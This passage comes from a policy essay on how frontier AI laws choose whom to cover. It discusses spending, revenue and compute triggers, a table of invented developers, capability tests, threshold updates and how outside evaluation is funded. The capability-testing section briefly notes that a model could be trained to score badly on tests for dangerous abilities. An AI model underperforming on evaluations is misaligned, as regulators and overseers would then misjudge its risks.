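Use-based rules can also slow the spread of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who finds that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology come mostly from its spread through the economy, not its invention. If every use needs an impact assessment, senior managers will decide which uses are worth the paperwork, and employees will experiment less. This is a good argument against bills like Texas's HB 1709, which attached procedural requirements to a broad range of uses, but a much weaker one against an ordinary ban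 on fraud, which requires no assessment.

Their alternative borrows from financial regulation. American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies, partly because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. It regulates drugs individually because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, since a developer has to keep monitoring a widely used system for new kinds of attack.

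Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company might have to report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in its systems, and on how it tested for them. Between reports, it might have to disclose any decision likely to make its systems much more capable, whether or not the result counted as a new model. The duties could range from disclosure to constant inspections like those at nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour some transparency but take no position on the rest.

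Proponents of a spending trigger expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. It may also be easier to check, since accountants already audit the spending of most large companies. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

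Research spending still needs a careful definition. Suppose a company pays its researchers $300 million a year and buys $2 billion of chips that will last four years, half of them for research. If the law counts the cost of the research chips when the company buys them, the company's research spending that year is $1.3 billion, which exceeds the threshold. If the law spreads that cost over four years, the figure is $550 million and the company is exempt.

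A company might also try to evade the rule by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

### Capable small firms and rich harmless ones

More seriously, a company's size can be a poor guide to what its models can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, describes general thresholds based on the developer as undesirable for this reason and gives DeepSeek as an example.

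A firm that had $50 million in revenue, spent $400 million a year on research and matched the leading laboratories would fall below both a $1 billion spending trigger and a $500 million revenue trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, rules for the largest companies will still be necessary but may not be enough, and they say they have no "very good answer" for the other firms. They suggest a separate company-based rule if only a manageable number of firms have the dangerous ability. If many do, they recommend massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They worry that strict limits on who may possess capable models would threaten personal liberty, and doubt that they would work without close international cooperation.

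This problem has become much more urgent since the paper came out in July 2025, because a Chinese open-weight model now roughly matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview at hacking.

A small firm that reaches the frontier will probably attract investors and may soon spend $1 billion a year, but a law can take time to cover it. California's SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rise sharply in January 2027 will not count as a large frontier developer until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law reduces this delay by counting planned spending.

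The opposite error is less harmful. Suppose a bank spends $1.2 billion a year developing general-purpose assistants for its own staff, all far behind the frontier. The sample law would probably cover the bank, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that developer-based thresholds may include rich firms that are merely exploring AI. The earlier illustrative compliance cost of $2 million would be less than 0.2% of that spending. The burden on the regulator might be greater, because its few experts would have to read the bank's reports as well as those from frontier laboratories.

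A law could exempt the bank by covering only companies that have also trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. The heavier duties in California's SB 53 already depend on both compute and revenue, and Anthropic's framework would combine compute with either revenue or research spending. But adding a required condition can only narrow a law's coverage, so the compute condition would exempt the harmless bank without bringing in the capable small firm. To cover that firm, the law would need an alternative condition, joined by "or", which would also bring in more harmless companies.

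### Five developers under four triggers

Counting a trigger's errors requires deciding whom the rule should cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The table is based on the assumption that a rule should cover developers at that level and exempt everyone else. All five developers in the table are invented.

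| Developer | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading laboratory:** 5 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $10 billion research; at the frontier | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Startup:** open-weight model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million revenue, $60 million research; 18 months behind | Covered (error) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
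| **University group:** 4 × 10^24 FLOP, no revenue, $10 million research; several years behind | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| **Low-revenue firm:** 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $50 million revenue, $400 million research; at the frontier | Covered | Exempt (error) | Exempt (error) | Exempt (error) |
| **Fine-tuner:** adds 10^23 FLOP to the startup's model, $5 million revenue, $2 million research; 18 months behind | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

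Each trigger misclassifies one developer. The 10^25 threshold correctly covers the low-revenue firm but wrongly covers the startup, and the other three triggers exclude both. A threshold of 4 × 10^25 would classify all five developers correctly, but only because of the numbers chosen here. It would wrongly cover a less efficient startup that needed 6 × 10^25 operations to build the same model.

The revenue condition changes nothing in this table, because the 10^26 threshold already exempts every small developer. It would matter for a developer that had trained a model above the threshold but had little revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. Revenue is a reasonable measure if the purpose is to protect startups from costs they can't afford, but a revenue floor also exempts small companies with dangerous models.

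No formula gives the right figure for the floor. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* asks startups for their views on the figure and recommends reviewing it periodically.

The fine-tuner is exempt only if the law ignores the original developer's computing. If the law counted both, the total would be 3.01 × 10^25, and a company that had added only a third of one percent to the original developer's computing would exceed the 10^25 trigger.

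All four triggers also leave out the computing that a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds do not cover it. The paper cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier ability from below a training threshold: using a lot of this computing, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model. If the fine-tuner in the table reached the frontier by using much more computing to run its model, it would remain exempt under all four triggers.

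Covering the startup might be justified if lawmakers are especially worried about open weights. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may need a lower threshold for some duties, since nobody can recall them. The Future Society estimates that testing and documenting a model of this size would cost about €1 million, which is roughly 2% of the startup's research budget. That seems bearable, but a duty to monitor every downloaded copy would not be.

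### Testing what a model can do

An accurate test of capability would sort all five developers correctly. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) recommends that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition of frontier AI based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly.

The main difficulty is that no standard test exists. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, different evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer could train a model to score badly on a test for dangerous abilities. Evaluators can show that a model has an ability but can rarely prove that it lacks one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's federal proposal specifies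 pre-emption in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessor institutions that the rest of the proposal depends on, most of which do not exist yet.

The result also comes too late to decide whether a company must protect its weights during training, and a startup might be unable to tell investors in advance whether its next model would bring new legal duties.

Finally, someone has to pay to test the models of developers who turn out to be exempt. The Future Society estimates that an external evaluation of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP costs €101,000, so screening 50 such models would cost about €5 million. A university group could not easily pay its share.

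Using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, works better than relying on either measure alone. A law could require a capability test for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations and impose heavier duties only on developers whose models were near the frontier. It would treat all five developers correctly. The leading laboratory and the low-revenue firm would owe the heavier duties, the startup would take one test and then be exempt, and the university group and the fine-tuner would not have to do anything. The law would still miss an exceptionally efficient model below 10^25, such as DeepSeek-V3, so the government would need the power to order a test of a model below the threshold when it had good reason to suspect a dangerous ability.

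### Keeping the threshold up to date

The number of models above a fixed computing threshold can grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence in each range. They project how much computing developers will use and how they will divide it among models of different sizes. The forecast relies on patterns from 2017 to 2023, so it could be too high if developers now put more of their effort into efficient training.

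A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a much steadier number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year in Kumar and Manning's median forecast. It would give regulators a predictable amount of work and release older models from the rules as larger ones were trained.

But this threshold would depend on how much compute the largest training run used, which companies often keep secret. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If one company then trained a model with 10^28, the threshold would jump to 10^27, and the safety law would exempt every rival whose models used less than that, even one with an equally capable model.

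An agency could instead update the threshold using several kinds of evidence, as the European Commission already can. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that Congress could let an agency put a new rule into effect before collecting public comments. It also cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval.

If the agency can change the rule quickly, small companies might become subject to it before they have a chance to object. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the agency change the compute threshold but not the revenue floor. The agency could then respond quickly to more efficient training, but it couldn't impose the heaviest duties on startups with revenue below that floor.

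### Tiers, grace periods and research

A law can increase a developer's duties in tiers. California has two tiers, and the FRONTIER Act would also vary duties with the size of the developer. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its cosponsors, described the bill as focused on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance. Tiers reduce the harm of covering a startup by accident, because a startup in the lowest tier might only have to file a short report. They also make the law more complicated, and each boundary gives companies a reason to stay just below it.

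A grace period would help a company that grows past a law's threshold, because it could hire staff and prepare documents without delaying a release. The Great American AI Act draft would give large developers a year from enactment to hire an auditor, and a law could give companies that qualify later a year from the date they do. But AI changes a lot in a year, and a company's first frontier model may also be the first one it doesn't know how to control. It would be safer to require companies to report incidents and protect model weights immediately, and to allow extra time for audits and published frameworks.

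Outside researchers who test AI models often risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because many companies' terms of service forbid such work. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for people who do this research in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares it to the protections for outside cybersecurity testers. Small developers might benefit most, because they would get free testing that they could not afford to buy. However, an attacker might pose as a researcher, so the law would need rules on how researchers conduct tests and when they publish the flaws they find.

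A university group that trains its own model would need a separate research exemption. The exemption is easy to justify while the model stays in the laboratory, but if the group publishes the weights, criminals can use the model just as they would a commercial one. The exemption could therefore cover experiments but still require a safety test before the group releases a model with abilities near the frontier.

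### Rules for a few and rules for everyone

Legislators can also combine process rules for a few frontier developers with output rules for everyone. The Center for Data Innovation recommends keeping frontier laws focused on exceptional risks, and treats discrimination, surveillance and data misuse separately, under rules that depend on how people use a system. A small firm would then have no frontier paperwork but would still be liable for fraud or an unlawful hiring decision.

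This division leaves a gap for the low-revenue firm in the table, which could cause more harm than it could pay for. A short list of duties for all developers, such as reporting serious incidents, would help close it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that incident reporting puts little burden on a company until something goes wrong. It recommends starting with a narrow definition of an incident, requiring reports from developers and accepting voluntary ones from users. Regulators should still expect to miss many incidents, because compliance with some other mandatory reporting rules is low, including those for adverse reactions to vaccines.

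Open-weight developers often can't see what happens to their models after release, so voluntary reports from users would be especially useful for these models. The companies that host the models could also publish their download counts, so that regulators could see which models are spreading without asking volunteer developers for information they don't have.

### Who pays for outside evaluation

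Outside evaluation could be the most expensive duty for a small frontier developer, and how evaluators are paid affects whether they deserve trust. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, warns against copying credit rating agencies. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky mortgage investments received top grades. He prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, an independent organisation that has long tested how products fail.

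Anthropic suggests that the government could fund evaluators directly or that the industry could pay into a common fund. It also says a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself. Public money would spare small developers the entire cost of evaluation, but taxpayers would pay to test products from some very rich companies, and Congress could cut the budget in any year.

An industry fund could set fees in proportion to revenue. Suppose four companies need evaluations that cost $10 million in total, and their revenues are $20 billion, $4 billion, $1 billion and $50 million. If they split the bill equally, each pays $2.5 million, which is 5% of the smallest company's revenue. If each pays the same percentage of its revenue, about 0.04%, the largest company pays about $8 million and the smallest about $20,000.

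Scaled fees would let legislators lower a threshold without putting most of the cost on small companies. The low-revenue firm in the table could receive the same evaluation as the leading laboratory at a price it could easily afford. But its staff would still spend time answering questions, and its release might still be delayed. The evaluators would also get most of their money from one company, so someone other than that company would need to choose them and set their budget.

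Lawfare describes a related proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer with the force of law. A government agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal its decisions to the agency and then to a federal court. Critics worry that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would stifle development. Lawfare proposes to address these concerns by carefully designing the organisation's governance and its relationship with the agency. Voting rights would be among the most important details for a small developer, because if votes were proportional to fees, the largest company in the example above would have 80% of them.
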